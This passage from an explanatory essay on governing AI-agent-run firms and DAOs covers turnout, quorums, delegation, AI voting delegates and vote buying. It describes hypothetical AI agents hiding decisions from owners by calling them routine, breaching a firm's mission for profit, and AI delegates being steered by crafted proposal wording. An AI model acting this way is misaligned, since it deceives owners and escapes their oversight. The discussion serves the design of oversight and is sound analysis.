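Suppose the tokens are worth $100 million and the proposal would destroy a fifth of that. A whale with 10 percent of the tokens would lose only $2 million on its stake, but would have to buy another 40 percent, pushing up the price. A whale with 45 percent would lose $9 million but need only another 5 percent. A whale with 80 percent would not need to buy any, but would lose $16 million. The danger is greatest when a whale has a mid-sized stake, because it can complete a majority cheaply and other owners still bear much of the damage.

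Han and colleagues find that three things reduce the conflict between a large tokenholder, or whale, and the platform's users. A more valuable platform gives the whale more to lose. Tokens that are hard to trade make a majority more expensive to buy, though this protects users less as the whale nears a majority. Rules that lock up voters' tokens for a time prevent the whale from selling before it bears the consequences of its vote.

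In the model, every user votes against the harmful proposal. At the turnout DAOs actually get, a whale could often win with far less than half of the tokens, so *T* would be smaller and the danger would probably start at smaller holdings than in the model.

The paper tests its predictions on 570 DAOs that voted on Snapshot, a free voting site, between July 2020 and September 2024. The median number of voters was 28, and the three largest cast an average of 68 percent of the votes. The paper measures concentration by adding up the squares of each voter's share of the votes, which gives 1 for a single voter and almost 0 for a large number of equal ones. It estimates that when this index rose by a typical amount (one standard deviation) in a DAO with almost no concentration to begin with, the value of deposits on the platform grew 3.9 percentage points less the following week. At the sample's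 average concentration, the paper's equation implies that growth was about two points lower.

The study used airdrops to get closer to cause and effect. In an airdrop, a DAO gives away tokens, which spreads out its votes. The results were similar, but an airdrop also advertises the DAO, which could attract deposits even if spreading out votes had no effect.

The evidence on lock-ups is harder to take at face value. DAOs that tied voting to locked tokens had weekly deposit growth 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points higher than the others. Over a year, even the lower figure would compound to more than sixteen times the deposits. The paper acknowledges that locking tokens can also raise measured deposits automatically. The number of users, which does not have that flaw, grew 3.5 to 5.7 points a week faster, which is smaller but still a very large gain. Lock-ups may well help, but probably by much less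 than this.

### Small shareholders and large institutions

Shareholders vote far more than token holders, though most of the difference comes from institutions. *Proxy Voting Statistics & Trends* (Morrison, 2025) uses data from Broadridge, which handles voting for US brokers. It reports that retail investors voted 28 percent of their shares in the first half of 2025, a nine-year low, while institutions voted 76.6 percent of theirs, a ten-year low. Institutions owned 71 percent of the shares and retail investors 29 percent, so overall turnout was a little over 62 percent.

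Broadridge's *2026 Proxy Season Key Stats and Performance Ratings* gives an average quorum of 84 percent. Quorum is a poor measure of how many owners paid attention, because US brokers may vote on routine matters for customers who send no instructions, and those shares count toward it.

An agent-run firm with only individual owners would have no pension funds or asset managers to lift its turnout, so the retail figure of 28 percent is the better guide. Even that may be optimistic, because it counts shares, which gives more weight to the larger retail holders. Still, it is more than six times the DAO median. Voting is easier for shareholders in some ways, since their brokers send them the voting papers and they can vote online without paying a fee.

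Small shareholders also seem to choose when to vote. Brav, Cain and Zytnick (2022), in *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process*, studied a nearly complete set of US ownership and voting records. Turnout rose with the size of the stake and the expected benefit of winning, and fell when voting took more effort, much as the theory of rational apathy predicts. But some people voted despite having almost no chance of affecting the result, which suggests that they value taking part. Those who voted tended to oppose the managers of companies that were doing badly.

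### Paying voters, asking less often and moving the quorum

Paying owners to vote is the most direct remedy, but in the $100 million firm, paying each owner $40 for an hour's reading would use up the $2 million. A small payment would be affordable, but the firm could check only whether owners had voted, not whether they had read anything. It might pay for thousands of careless votes that outweigh the careful ones. Madhwal and colleagues warn that badly designed pay can reward activity that is easy to measure and entrench those who already hold positions. Paying a few delegates for thorough work would be cheaper.

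Some DAOs reward commitment instead. Curve, a token exchange, gives more votes and a larger share of rewards to holders who lock up their tokens for longer, up to four years. This favors patient owners, but also those who can afford to tie up their money.

Holding fewer votes may help small owners more. In *Is DAO Governance Fostering Democracy?*, Peña-Calvin, Duenas-Cid and Ahmed counted 2,547 completed proposals in Decentraland, a virtual world governed by its users, between May 2021 and June 2024. That is more than two a day, and about a fifth were about adding a place to a list of points of interest or removing one. Few people with a job could have kept up or would have wanted to, and the median voter took part in four proposals over the three years.

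An agent-run firm could leave such matters to the agent and ask owners to vote on only a few large questions each year. The owners should define in advance which questions count as large, because if the agent decides, it can keep a decision from them by calling it routine.

Standing instructions go further, because owners need to give them only once. The fund manager Vanguard lets investors choose a policy for casting their share of a fund's votes. Vanguard (2026) reports that more than half a million have done so, after a more than sixfold increase. A general policy on directors and executive pay would give little guidance on whether a shop's stock fits its mission, but an agent-run firm could offer its own policies, such as "support any pause the independent reviewer recommends". Balietti and colleagues suggest AI agents that watch for relevant proposals and vote according to an owner's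 stated preferences, but warn that such agents may miss a change in circumstances that a person would notice.

Raising the quorum prevents a handful of voters from deciding for everyone, but it can also prevent any decision. Madhwal and colleagues found that in 11 of the 54 DAOs, the quorum exceeded the total votes that holders had delegated. Even if every delegate had voted in favor, no proposal could have passed until holders delegated more tokens.

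A high quorum can also reward opponents of a proposal for not voting. Suppose a DAO's quorum is 40 million votes of any kind, and owners with 35 million votes support a proposal while owners with 10 million oppose it. If the opponents vote, they help the proposal reach the quorum and it passes, but if they don't vote, it fails. Uniswap avoids this by counting only votes in favor toward its quorum.

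Lowering the quorum makes it easier to pass decisions but leaves them to whoever votes. In about two-thirds of the DAOs where the quorum was within reach, the largest delegate could meet it alone. Attackers have also used low turnout to seize treasuries.

The right quorum for an agent-run firm depends on what happens when a vote fails. If the agent requests a higher spending limit and too few owners vote, the old limit stays and the owners are no worse off. If the owners try to stop the agent and too few vote, it keeps running. So the firm could require a high quorum to widen the agent's powers and a low one to pause it. A competitor with a small stake might then try to disrupt the business with repeated pauses, so each pause would have to be short unless a larger vote extended it.

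### Whether low turnout does harm

Token prices give little sign that DAOs with higher turnout do better than others, which is a reason to worry less about low turnout. Across 40 DAOs, Madhwal and colleagues found no reliable link between participation and average monthly returns. In a sample of 27, Bitcoin's movements explained 25.9 percent of the monthly variation in token returns. Adding the concentration of votes and the number of delegates raised this to only 26.2 percent.

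They also looked at prices around the end of 1,806 votes. Over 11 days, the tokens did 1.7 percentage points worse against Bitcoin than usual. But many of these periods overlapped, and after removing the overlaps, they could no longer distinguish the effect from chance.

This is weak evidence that governance is harmless. The researchers measured governance in October 2026 but returns from as early as 2021, when a DAO may have had quite different voters. DAOs that had collapsed were less likely to be in the sample. If traders already know that a DAO is badly run, its token will be cheap from the start and can earn ordinary returns afterwards. Han and colleagues measured concentration week by week and looked at deposits and users, which may be why they found a link that doesn't appear in the price data.

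Low turnout may also mean that people are content. In Decentraland, 15 voters held more than half of the voting power, but the winning option received on average 87 percent of the voting power used and 76 percent of the individual votes. About one proposal in seven passed unanimously. Peña-Calvin and colleagues conclude that the large holders did not seem to be imposing their will, and found no correlation between people's voting power and how often they voted. A small holder who expected to agree with the result had little reason to vote.

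This argument is weak because the figures include only voters, and holders who disagreed may have given up or sold. Stronger evidence of contentment would be absent owners returning when something goes wrong, as Arbitrum's holders did after the news alerted them. Even owners who are happy to leave a firm alone need someone to alert them to problems.

### A breach that costs the owners nothing

The $40 example assumed that the agent was wasting money. Suppose instead that it breaks the firm's mission but raises the firm's value by 2 percent, perhaps by replacing durable goods with cheaper ones that sell better. Each owner is now $40 richer and would lose that gain if a vote stopped the agent, so the only reason left to vote against it is belief in the mission.

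Ordinary shareholders show limited conviction of this kind. Broadridge's *Individual investor ownership and voting is rising* reports that in the 2024 season, individuals cast 14.8 percent of their voted shares for environmental and social proposals, compared with 22.4 percent for institutions. Such proposals again received considerably less support than governance proposals, according to Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026). Proposals for companies to disclose their political spending were an exception, averaging 42 percent support in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Political Spending Disclosure Proposals Draw 42% Support in Broadridge Data* (2026), compared with 27.9 percent for all shareholder proposals. These figures measure support rather than turnout, and some shareholders may have shared a proposal's aim but disliked its wording.

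Owners may not get to vote on such questions at all. The number of environmental and social proposals put to a vote fell 47 percent between 2025 and 2026. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) also proposes to leave the role of shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own documents. A firm that wants its owners to guard its mission should therefore give them the right, in its own rules, to call such a vote.

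People who buy into a firm because of its mission may behave differently from ordinary shareholders. Balietti and colleagues describe ConstitutionDAO, in which thousands of people contributed more than $40 million within days to bid for a rare copy of the US Constitution and display it publicly. That cause was simple and required them to act only once, so the same enthusiasm may not carry over to the much duller work of checking an AI agent's conduct year after year.

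Among ordinary investors, then, a profitable breach would probably draw fewer opposing votes than a loss of the same size. Among committed owners it might draw more, but if stakes are tradable, some of those owners will sell over the years to people who care mainly about the return. A profitable breach could speed this up, because the owners it offends have a reason to sell and the higher profits attract buyers who don't mind the breach.

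## Choosing delegates, human or AI

Owners who will not read every contract can give their votes to somebody who will. In a DAO, a holder does this by naming a delegate's address in a blockchain transaction. The program then adds the holder's tokens to the delegate's votes. If the delegate does not vote, those tokens go unused. Fan, Shu and Xie (2025), in *Is There Wisdom Among the DAO Crowd?*, cite research in which 45 percent of DAOs allowed some form of delegation.

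Delegation is the usual answer to low turnout because it lowers the total cost of reading proposals. In the $100 million firm with 50,000 equal owners, a bad contract cost each owner $40, about the value of the hour it took to read. If 20 delegates read the contract instead of every owner, the total cost of reading it would fall from $2 million to $800. Each owner would still have to choose a delegate, but could do so once rather than before every vote.

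*DAO Decentralization* (2023) proves that delegation can also spread power. The paper treats holders who never vote as one bloc, the "inactivity whale", because they behave alike. Suppose inactive holders own 80 of 100 tokens and five active voters own four each. If the inactive holders delegate 60 tokens evenly among the five, each voter has 16 votes and the largest bloc shrinks from 80 to the 20 tokens that remain inactive. If all 60 go to one voter, the largest bloc is that voter's 64, which is still less than 80, so by this measure power has spread. But that delegate can now decide every vote alone, which the inactive bloc never did. Whether delegation helps therefore depends on how evenly holders spread their votes among delegates.

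Holders delegate less than the arithmetic would justify. In *What happens when anyone can be your representative?*, the political scientist Andrew Hall summarizes his study with Sho Miyazaki of 18 DAOs from 2021 to 2023, which covered more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals. Holders had delegated only about 17 percent of voting power, and delegates took part in a third of votes on average. If large and small delegates voted equally often, they would cast less than 6 percent of all voting power in a typical decision. Addresses that had voted more often were also more likely to delegate, so delegation mostly served people who were already paying attention.

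Raw counts of delegations overstate how much holders rely on others. In many DAOs, tokens carry no votes until their holder delegates them, so holders who want to cast their own votes have to name themselves as delegate. Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, found that 45,664 of 49,635 delegations at Uniswap, or 92 percent, were self-delegations.

The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), a DAO that manages readable names for blockchain addresses, countered voter apathy by requiring people to choose a delegate when they claimed their free tokens. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) found that, on average, about 60 percent of ENS holders were represented in a vote, either by voting themselves or through a delegate who voted, and cites this as a reason to require the choice. Delegation was still concentrated in a few hands, however. Messias and Ide report that by June 2025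 the most popular ENS delegate had 6,614 delegations, and a single delegate held half of all the delegated votes.

### A few delegates hold most of the votes

ENS is close to the norm. Among the 52 DAOs for which Madhwal and colleagues had delegate data, the largest delegate held a median of 41.6 percent of the delegated votes. The five largest held 88.7 percent and the ten largest 97.8 percent. In the median DAO, two delegates were enough for a majority.

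The largest delegate could meet the quorum alone in 24 of the 38 DAOs where the quorum was reachable. The same was true in 14 of the 23 that had completed a proposal in the past year, so abandoned projects do not explain the result.

Suppose a DAO has 50 million tokens and a quorum of 4 million, and holders have delegated 10 million of the tokens. A delegate with 42 percent of the delegated votes has 4.2 million and meets the quorum alone. That delegate decides the outcome if nobody else votes, but loses by 5.8 million to 4.2 million if all the other delegates vote the other way.

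Madhwal and colleagues caution that their figures show what large delegates could do, not that they collude. Large delegates may disagree with each other, and a proposal that meets the quorum can still fail to win a majority. Power may also be more concentrated than the figures suggest if one person controls several of the largest delegates.

Hall and Miyazaki found that the most powerful delegates usually hold a small fraction of the tokens in circulation. In the example, 4.2 million votes represent only 8.4 percent of the supply, and the delegate dominates because most holders do not take part. Those holders could outvote the delegate, but only if they register or delegate before the record date, when many will not yet know that the vote matters.

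The problem does not seem to go away as a DAO grows. Madhwal and colleagues found that DAOs with more valuable tokens had more delegates, but found no clear sign that votes were spread more evenly among them. They compared only 28 DAOs, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

Pahari and colleagues trace part of the concentration to rules that DAOs adopted for good reasons, such as registration. Registration lets a DAO keep treasury tokens and employees' unearned tokens out of its votes. But in the 36 DAOs that require it, holders had registered an average of only 21 percent of the eligible tokens. At that level, someone with 11 percent of the eligible tokens has a majority of the registered votes. Only four of the 36 DAOs had registered more than half, and two of those register holders automatically. Goldfinch, a lending service that checks its voters' identities, had registered less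 than half a percent of its tokens.

Staking concentrates votes in another way. Fifteen of the DAOs require voters to stake, or lock up, their tokens. The lock-up was meant to give power to patient owners, but at some DAOs the power has gone largely to intermediaries. Many holders want the income from a long lock-up but also want to be able to sell, so intermediaries lock up the tokens themselves and give holders a tradable substitute that pays most of the income but carries no vote. As a result, Convex controls 53 percent of the votes at Curve and 46 percent at Frax, StakeDAO controls 57 percent at Angle, and Aura controls 65 percent at Balancer.

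Delegation itself had a smaller and less consistent effect. In a fifth of the DAOs, the ten largest delegates' share of the votes exceeded that of the ten largest direct voters by more than five percentage points. The gap was widest, at 19.5 points, at Gitcoin, which funds open-source software. The gap was negligible in about 40 percent of the DAOs with delegation, because holders seldom delegated.

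Pahari and colleagues found that delegated votes were less concentrated than direct ones in only one DAO, 0x, which makes software for trading tokens. 0x was also the only DAO they studied that let a holder split votes among several delegates, and they credit this rule for the difference. But they did not compare 0x before and after it introduced the rule, and their evidence comes from a single DAO with few voters, where holders had registered only about 5 percent of the tokens.

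Splitting votes could help small owners even if its effect on concentration is modest. If an agent-run firm let owners divide their votes by subject, an owner could give votes on contracts to a lawyer and votes on the mission to a consumer group. Pahari and colleagues also want exchanges to use splitting to pass votes on to the customers whose tokens they hold, rather than vote those tokens themselves. Binance, the largest exchange, registered to vote at Uniswap in 2022, but the outcry led it to withdraw and call the registration a mistake.

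Two of the 48 DAOs, Illuvium and ParagonsDAO, elect councils instead. Each council has seven members, who serve six months and have one vote each, regardless of how many votes they won. No member can hold 42 percent of the power, but holders cannot take their votes back until the term ends. Pahari and colleagues object that a council makes a DAO resemble a traditional organization. That would matter less to an agent-run firm, which would probably need a board anyway.

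### How holders choose, and whether they switch

Holders seem to consider a delegate's record. Hall and Miyazaki found that delegates who voted more often attracted more votes. Attracting votes may also lead delegates to vote more often, since research cited by Messias and Ide suggests that people become more engaged once others have delegated to them. Hall and Miyazaki also found that holders of medium-small stakes delegated most. Some DAOs have built websites that list delegates with their positions and voting records. In *Liquid Democracy* (2025), Hall reports that such programs increased delegation by roughly 25 percent.

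The order in which these websites list delegates can affect who receives votes. On Tally, a user can sort delegates by voting power, by number of delegations or at random. Messias and Ide argue that sorting by size sends more votes to delegates who already have many. Well-known names benefit too. At Compound, the delegates with the most followers include the investment firms a16z and Polychain. Hall advises a16z's crypto research team, but he recommends that websites stop sorting delegates by size, which would work against firms like these.

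Messias and Ide also asked whether delegates share the interests of the people they represent. They used a language model to sort forum users by what they wrote about, such as treasury spending or the principles of governance. They conclude that delegations often do not match holders' priorities, and suggest matching tools like Wahl-O-Mat, a German website that compares a voter's opinions with parties' positions. The evidence for a mismatch is thin, because the researchers could link only 391 people's posts to blockchain addresses, and people who argue on governance forums are unlikely to resemble those who pick a delegate and never return. Droll et al. propose an AI system that would recommend delegates, but warn that if the model's workings are hidden, somebody could corrupt it without users noticing.

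Few token holders seem to reconsider their choice of delegate. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) examined the Cardano blockchain, where token holders choose representatives to vote on their behalf. Between September 2024 and August 2025, 220,784 accounts delegated to 1,373 representatives, and 94.3 percent of them never switched. The paper reports that this inertia persists even when a representative stops voting or drifts away from the delegator's views. Some of these accounts had chosen only recently, and others were no doubt satisfied, so they had not all forgotten about their choice. Still, ten representatives held nearly half of the active voting power, and very few of their delegators gave them any reason to worry about losing it.

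A large block of votes can go unused when a token holder leaves it delegated to someone who doesn't vote. According to *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (2022), Uniswap's second-largest delegate had almost 12.8 million votes, all from a single address, and had never voted. Those votes equal almost a third of the 40 million that a Uniswap proposal needs today.

The evidence from MakerDAO, a lending service that issues a digital dollar, is more encouraging. Fan and colleagues followed its delegates from October 2021 to October 2023. They counted a vote as correct if it supported a proposal that significantly raised the price of MakerDAO's token or opposed one that significantly lowered it. Delegates who voted correctly more often gained more votes the following month. A typical difference in correctness (one standard deviation) was associated with 1.5 percentage points more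 growth in votes, three-quarters of the average growth rate.

Both findings can be true because the Cardano study counted accounts and the MakerDAO study counted tokens. A few attentive holders with large stakes can move many tokens while thousands of small accounts do nothing. MakerDAO also had only about 38 active delegates at a time, who are easier to compare than Cardano's 1,373. If large holders explain the difference, small owners depend on them to discipline the delegates, and a firm with only small owners would lack that discipline.

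MakerDAO's delegations also expired after a year, so a delegate who wanted to continue had to win the votes again. An agent-run firm could copy this, but if most owners forgot to renew, turnout would collapse and no proposal could meet the quorum. A milder rule would end a delegation only after the delegate had missed several votes in a row, or had taken a job with the firm or one of its suppliers. The firm would then ask the affected owners to choose again.

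### Paid delegates and their other interests

Reading contracts for thousands of strangers is work, and the delegates who do it well may expect to be paid. MakerDAO paid delegates who disclosed their identity and any conflicts of interest. For a delegate with *n* tokens' worth of votes, the monthly pay was

$12,000 × min(1, √(*n* / 10,000)) × *M*,

where *M* adjusted the pay for how many of the polls in the previous 120 days the delegate had voted in and explained. Leaving *M* aside, a delegate with 100 tokens earned $1,200, one with 2,500 earned $6,000 and one with 10,000 or more earned $12,000. The square root favored small delegates, in order to attract newcomers.

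The pay scheme also gave delegates a reason to split their tokens. A delegate with 10,000 tokens who divided them among four identities would earn $24,000. The disclosure rule made this harder, but only if somebody checked. The adjustment for diligence rewarded delegates for voting and giving reasons, whether or not the reasons were good. A delegate could collect the full amount by following the majority and writing a plausible paragraph, which AI has since made almost effortless.

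What delegates own affects how they vote. Fan and colleagues found that delegates with more MakerDAO tokens voted correctly more often, and that those who held tokens that conflicted with MakerDAO's interests did so less often. The study probably underestimated the conflicts, since delegates could keep such tokens at addresses nobody linked to them. But delegates also did better on proposals that concerned tokens they had invested in, presumably because they knew more about those tokens. An outside investment can therefore indicate expertise or a conflict, and an owner cannot tell which from a list of holdings.

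The MakerDAO measure of a correct vote creates a larger problem for a firm with a mission. By that measure, a delegate who opposes a profitable breach of the mission votes incorrectly if the share price rises when the breach is approved. Owners who chose delegates from a ranking based on it would gradually remove those who defended the mission. A firm that publishes delegates' records should show how they voted on each question that involved the mission, and let owners judge.

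The owners also need to decide who sets delegates' pay and who else may pay them. If the managing agent can raise that pay or hire delegates as consultants, the delegates have a reason to keep the agent happy. A fixed fee in the firm's founding documents, which only the owners can change, would remove much of that risk.

### Fund managers and proxy advisers

Company shareholders have relied on others to vote for much longer than token holders have. When someone buys an index fund, the fund manager votes the shares. Fan and colleagues point out that fund managers have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in their investors' best interest, while DAO delegates face no regulatory penalty for negligence or a conflict of interest. But a token holder can dismiss a delegate in a minute and keep the tokens, whereas fund investors who disliked their manager's votes could traditionally only sell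 the fund.

Fund managers, who hold shares in thousands of companies, also face the reading problem. Many pay proxy advisers to study companies' voting papers and recommend how to vote. Two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, dominate the business. Each sells the same research to many clients, which is efficient, but a mistake or a questionable policy then affects many votes at once, especially when clients follow the advice automatically. ISS also sells governance services to companies whose proposals it assesses, a conflict of interest that critics have complained about for years.

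Hall notes in *Liquid Democracy* that BlackRock and State Street, like Vanguard, offer pass-through voting, which lets fund investors choose the policy for their share of the votes. Fan and colleagues cite theoretical work on how such programs can lead to inefficient delegation and coordination failures. Investors also have less choice than it seems, because proxy advisers wrote several of the policies on offer, and an investor who picks one of these may only be moving a vote from one large institution to another.

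| | Who decides the vote | What a dissatisfied owner can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAO delegate | A person or group the holder picks | Take the votes back at any time | Seldom has an enforceable duty |
| Fund manager | The fund company | Sell the fund | Investors rarely choose a fund for its votes |
| Proxy adviser | The institution, guided by the adviser | Complain to the institution or sell | One mistake reaches many clients |
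| Pass-through voting | The investor, by choosing a policy | Choose another policy | Policies are few and general |
| AI delegate | A program following instructions | Change the instructions or the program | Every copy can make the same mistake |

Some institutions have begun to replace proxy advisers with AI. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business said it would stop using outside advisers for its US votes and rely on an internal AI system, Proxy IQ, to help analyze them. JPMorgan has staff who can check the system's work and a legal duty to its clients. Small owners who used an AI delegate would have neither, so they would need good evidence that the delegate votes well.

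### An AI delegate that agreed with 93 percent of outcomes

The most detailed test so far, *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025), seems to offer that evidence. The researchers built an AI voter and tested it on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Aave, Uniswap and Arbitrum. For each proposal, the system collected the text, the forum discussion, the pattern of votes, similar past proposals and token price data. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then picked an option and wrote a justification. Its choice matched the final outcome 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 76.6 percent for the average human voter. Capponi and colleagues conclude that such an agent could stand in for an average voter.

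DAO proposals nearly always pass, however, so a delegate that approved everything would also agree with most outcomes. That share can be estimated from Messias and Ide's counts of blockchain records, which show that Aave carried out 670 of the 702 proposals that nobody canceled and Uniswap 59 of 63, or 95 percent combined. A program that always voted yes would have matched those outcomes slightly more often than DAO-AI matched the ones in its test.

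The comparison is rough because these proposals were binding and many had already passed a nonbinding poll, while DAO-AI worked on the polls, where more proposals probably fail. Approval is also less automatic in some DAOs. At Nouns, which was not in the DAO-AI study, only 64 percent of uncanceled proposals were carried out. But the study's own results support the same conclusion. DAO-AI matched the outcome for 99 percent of the yes-or-no proposals that called for a change, which made up three-quarters of the sample, compared with 64 percent of the yes-or-no proposals that did not call for one.

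DAO-AI scored much lower where voters disagreed. In 156 contested votes, in which the winning option had no more than 60 percent of the voting power, it picked the winner 54 percent of the time. On the 118 of these that were yes-or-no questions, it scored 58 percent, which is hard to distinguish from chance in such a small sample. In the contested votes, it sided with the majority of individual voters more than with the large holders. Small owners might welcome that, though the majority may have been wrong.

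Capponi and colleagues also found that, for yes-or-no proposals that called for a change, the token price rose after 45.9 percent of DAO-AI's choices and 45.7 percent of the voters'. They take this as a sign that DAO-AI's reasoning is economically valid. But DAO-AI and the voters made the same choice in almost every case, so the two figures could hardly have differed much.

Agreement with the outcome is a poor measure of a delegate. Tornado Cash's token holders approved a proposal that gave its author control of the DAO, and a delegate who also approved it would have been scored as accurate. Owners need a delegate mainly for the few proposals that everyone else misjudges. If 50 of 1,000 proposals are harmful and all 1,000 pass, a delegate that approves everything scores 100 percent, while one that rejects only the 50 harmful ones scores 95 percent.

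A delegate's instructions also matter. DAO-AI's prompt told it to choose the option that would maximize the organization's long-term growth. In a firm with a mission, the same prompt would produce a delegate that favored breaching the mission when that was profitable. GPT-4o mini was also a small model for its time. Current models would read a contract far better, but their scores on a test based on past outcomes would barely improve.

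Owners could learn more by having an independent tester add a harmful clause to some ordinary proposals, then count how many of these the AI caught and how many sound proposals it rejected. The altered proposals would have to look like the firm's real business so that the AI did not detect the test. The same test would work for human delegates willing to take it.

### Cheap attention and shared mistakes

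A great advantage of AI delegates is that they cost so little to use. If an AI agent could read a contract and its attachments for 20 cents, having a separate agent do so for each of the 50,000 owners would cost $10,000, compared with $2 million for an hour of each owner's time. An owner with $40 at stake would then have good reason to have every contract read, and could give the agent personal instructions about the mission.

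Vitalik Buterin proposed something similar for DAOs in February 2026. He argued that ordinary delegation leaves supporters with no influence after they pick a delegate, and that AI could address the shortage of attention without handing power to a few people. Each person would have an agent that votes according to preferences it infers from their writing, conversations and direct statements. If the agent was unsure about an important question, it would explain the question and ask the person. Capponi and colleagues mention that Arbitrum's community has discussed proposals for personalized voting agents, but their system voted only in a simulation.

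How dispersed an electorate of 50,000 personal agents was in practice would depend on how many different models the agents ran on. If 11 delegates each have a 10 percent chance of missing a harmful clause, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least six miss it and the clause passes is about 1 in 3,400. If all 11 run on the same model and miss the same things, the chance is 1 in 10, the same as for a single delegate. With different models, the chance would fall somewhere in between, because developers train them on much of the same text. Researchers measure concentration in DAOs by tallying votes by address, which would not show how many agents run on the same model.

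Delegates can also be manipulated, because they have to read proposals written by people who want them to pass. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) reviews evidence that carefully worded text can steer AI agents away from their instructions. Wording that works on one copy of a model may work on every copy, whereas human delegates have to be persuaded one by one. A managing agent that writes most of a firm's proposals might learn which phrasing gets approved without anyone intending it to, because it repeats the proposals that were approved. The paper also stresses that nobody can reverse a completed blockchain transaction, so an owner who later discovers that a delegate was manipulated may be too late to undo the result.

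Owners cannot yet rule out such failures by inspecting the software. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers can prove that a simple rule-based program follows its specification, but current methods cannot do this for a large language model. The paper reports isolated studies of AI in blockchain governance and no general framework for its security. Simple rules may therefore work better for some votes. An owner could have a plain program vote against any increase in the managing agent's spending limit unless the independent reviewer has approved it, and use a language model only for questions that require interpretation.

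The model's developer could become the most powerful party if the same model runs the firm and serves as the delegate for most of its owners, because one update could change both how the firm behaves and how its owners respond. Anthropic's shop experiment had this weakness on a small scale. The supervising agent ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. The conflict of interest would be greatest in a vote on whether to replace the managing agent with a competitor's. The delegates would be judging a rival of their own developer, and even if they judged it fairly, the owners could not easily tell.

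An agent-run firm could reduce this dependence by barring AI delegates that use the managing agent's model from votes on that agent's powers, pay or replacement. It would have to require delegates to disclose which model they use, and someone would have to verify the disclosures. It could also limit the share of votes that any one model may cast, though owners who prefer the best model would resent having to use the second best. A simpler arrangement is to keep a few paid human delegates and give them AI models from different developers to help read contracts. The delegates could concentrate on the contracts the models disagree about. They should also read a random sample of the contracts on which the models agree, because a mistake that all the models share would produce no disagreement.

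## Keeping votes from being sold

An owner who has no time to vote can delegate the vote or sell it. Vote buying means paying holders or delegates to vote a certain way, or renting their votes, without buying the tokens or shares themselves.

### Why a vote is cheap

In the $100 million firm with 50,000 equal owners, a contract that wastes $2 million costs each owner $40. Suppose the supplier who would profit from the contract offers $1 per vote. One owner's vote almost never decides the result. Even if the chance were one in a thousand, voting against the contract would save that owner only 4 cents on average, so the owner gains more by selling. Once 25,001 owners have accepted, the supplier has a majority for about $25,000 and every owner loses $40. An owner who foresaw this and refused to sell would still lose the $40 and wouldn't receive the $1.

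*SoK* credits Buterin with the argument that selling a vote cheaply can be rational. It adds that delegates might sell for even less than holders would, because they do not own most of the tokens they vote with, so they lose little when the price falls.

Buying tokens costs far more than renting votes and leaves the buyer, like the whale in Han and colleagues' model, with a share of any damage. Someone who rents votes may own no tokens, in which case the rent is their only cost.

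Wide ownership gives some protection, because a vote buyer has to deal with thousands of people instead of a few large holders. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) notes that buying votes on this scale is seldom realistic in secret-ballot elections. It is expensive and often criminal, and the buyer cannot easily check how people voted. In a DAO, a program can check the votes and make the payments, which saves the buyer much of this work.

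### Payment as normal business at Curve

Curve, the exchange that gives more votes to holders who lock up their tokens for longer, has had an open market in votes since 2021. Voters decide how to divide newly created Curve tokens among its trading pools. A pool with a larger share attracts more deposits. Businesses that depend on a pool therefore pay holders to vote for it, and participants openly call these payments bribes.

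*Emergent Outcomes of the veToken Model* (Lloyd, Ó Broin and Harrigan, 2023) found that payments for votes through one marketplace, Votium, totaled $248 million by March 2023. Almost half came from Frax, which issues a digital dollar. After the first eight rounds, the correlation between a pool's share of the payments and its share of the votes was 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. Voters who only want the best price would produce this pattern, because they would switch to any pool that paid more per vote until the difference disappeared.

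The payments increased turnout only on the questions where voters were paid. Of 9,551 addresses with locked Curve tokens, 2,555 voted on the division of rewards, while an average of 24 voted on proposals such as whether to admit a new pool.

Locked Curve tokens had an average of three and a half years left on their locks. But Convex, the intermediary with about half of Curve's votes, let holders of its own token decide how to cast them. Those holders lock their tokens for only 16 weeks and can sell their votes every two weeks. This arrangement gave control of the votes to people other than those who had made the long commitment.

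The market was still operating in 2026. Alea Research (2026) reproduces a Convex ballot from February that directs voters to "our friends at Votium for possible voting incentives". Blockworks' *Token Transparency* (2026) lists Votium's operator and a representative of Frax among the signatories of Convex's shared account. DefiLlama, a data website, counts the incentive payments as revenue for Convex's token holders.

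A poor choice in these votes wastes some of the new tokens issued in one round. Votes on who holds office or how to spend a treasury can do much more damage.

### Votes for rent in Arbitrum

LobbyFi extended vote selling to general decisions at Arbitrum and several other DAOs. Holders delegate their tokens to LobbyFi and can take them back at any time. LobbyFi sells the use of the combined votes, one proposal at a time, at a fixed price or by auction. Its team sets the prices and decides which proposals to sell votes on, and it can refuse any it considers harmful.

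CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO* reports that in spring 2025 one user paid 5 ETH, about $10,000, to rent 19.3 million votes in an election to Arbitrum's oversight and transparency committee. That was about 0.15 percent of the value of the tokens behind those votes. A holder who supplied 1,000 tokens, worth about $340, could have earned at most 52 cents. The candidate who received the votes voluntarily disclosed the deal and said they had not asked for the votes. The candidate finished in the top five, but only three seats were available.

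In *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance*, Colebrander and Nave list LobbyFi's prices for February and March 2025. Renting all of LobbyFi's votes cost between 0.45 ETH, for a vote on an audit program, and 18.85 ETH, for votes on network fees. Even the highest price was less than half a percent of the value of the tokens behind the votes. LobbyFi was meant for thousands of passive holders, but one of the 122 wallets that had delegated to it supplied more than 92 percent of the tokens. When that wallet delegated its 18 million tokens, LobbyFi's share of the votes on Arbitrum proposals rose from about 1 percent to about 10 percent.

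In the forum thread *DAO Discussion*, most Arbitrum delegates opposed a ban on selling votes. They expected a ban to make people sell votes in secret, and some argued that holders may do what they like with their votes. Others feared that people would stop trusting elections if seats looked bought. One group proposed capping the number of votes a voter could give to any one candidate.

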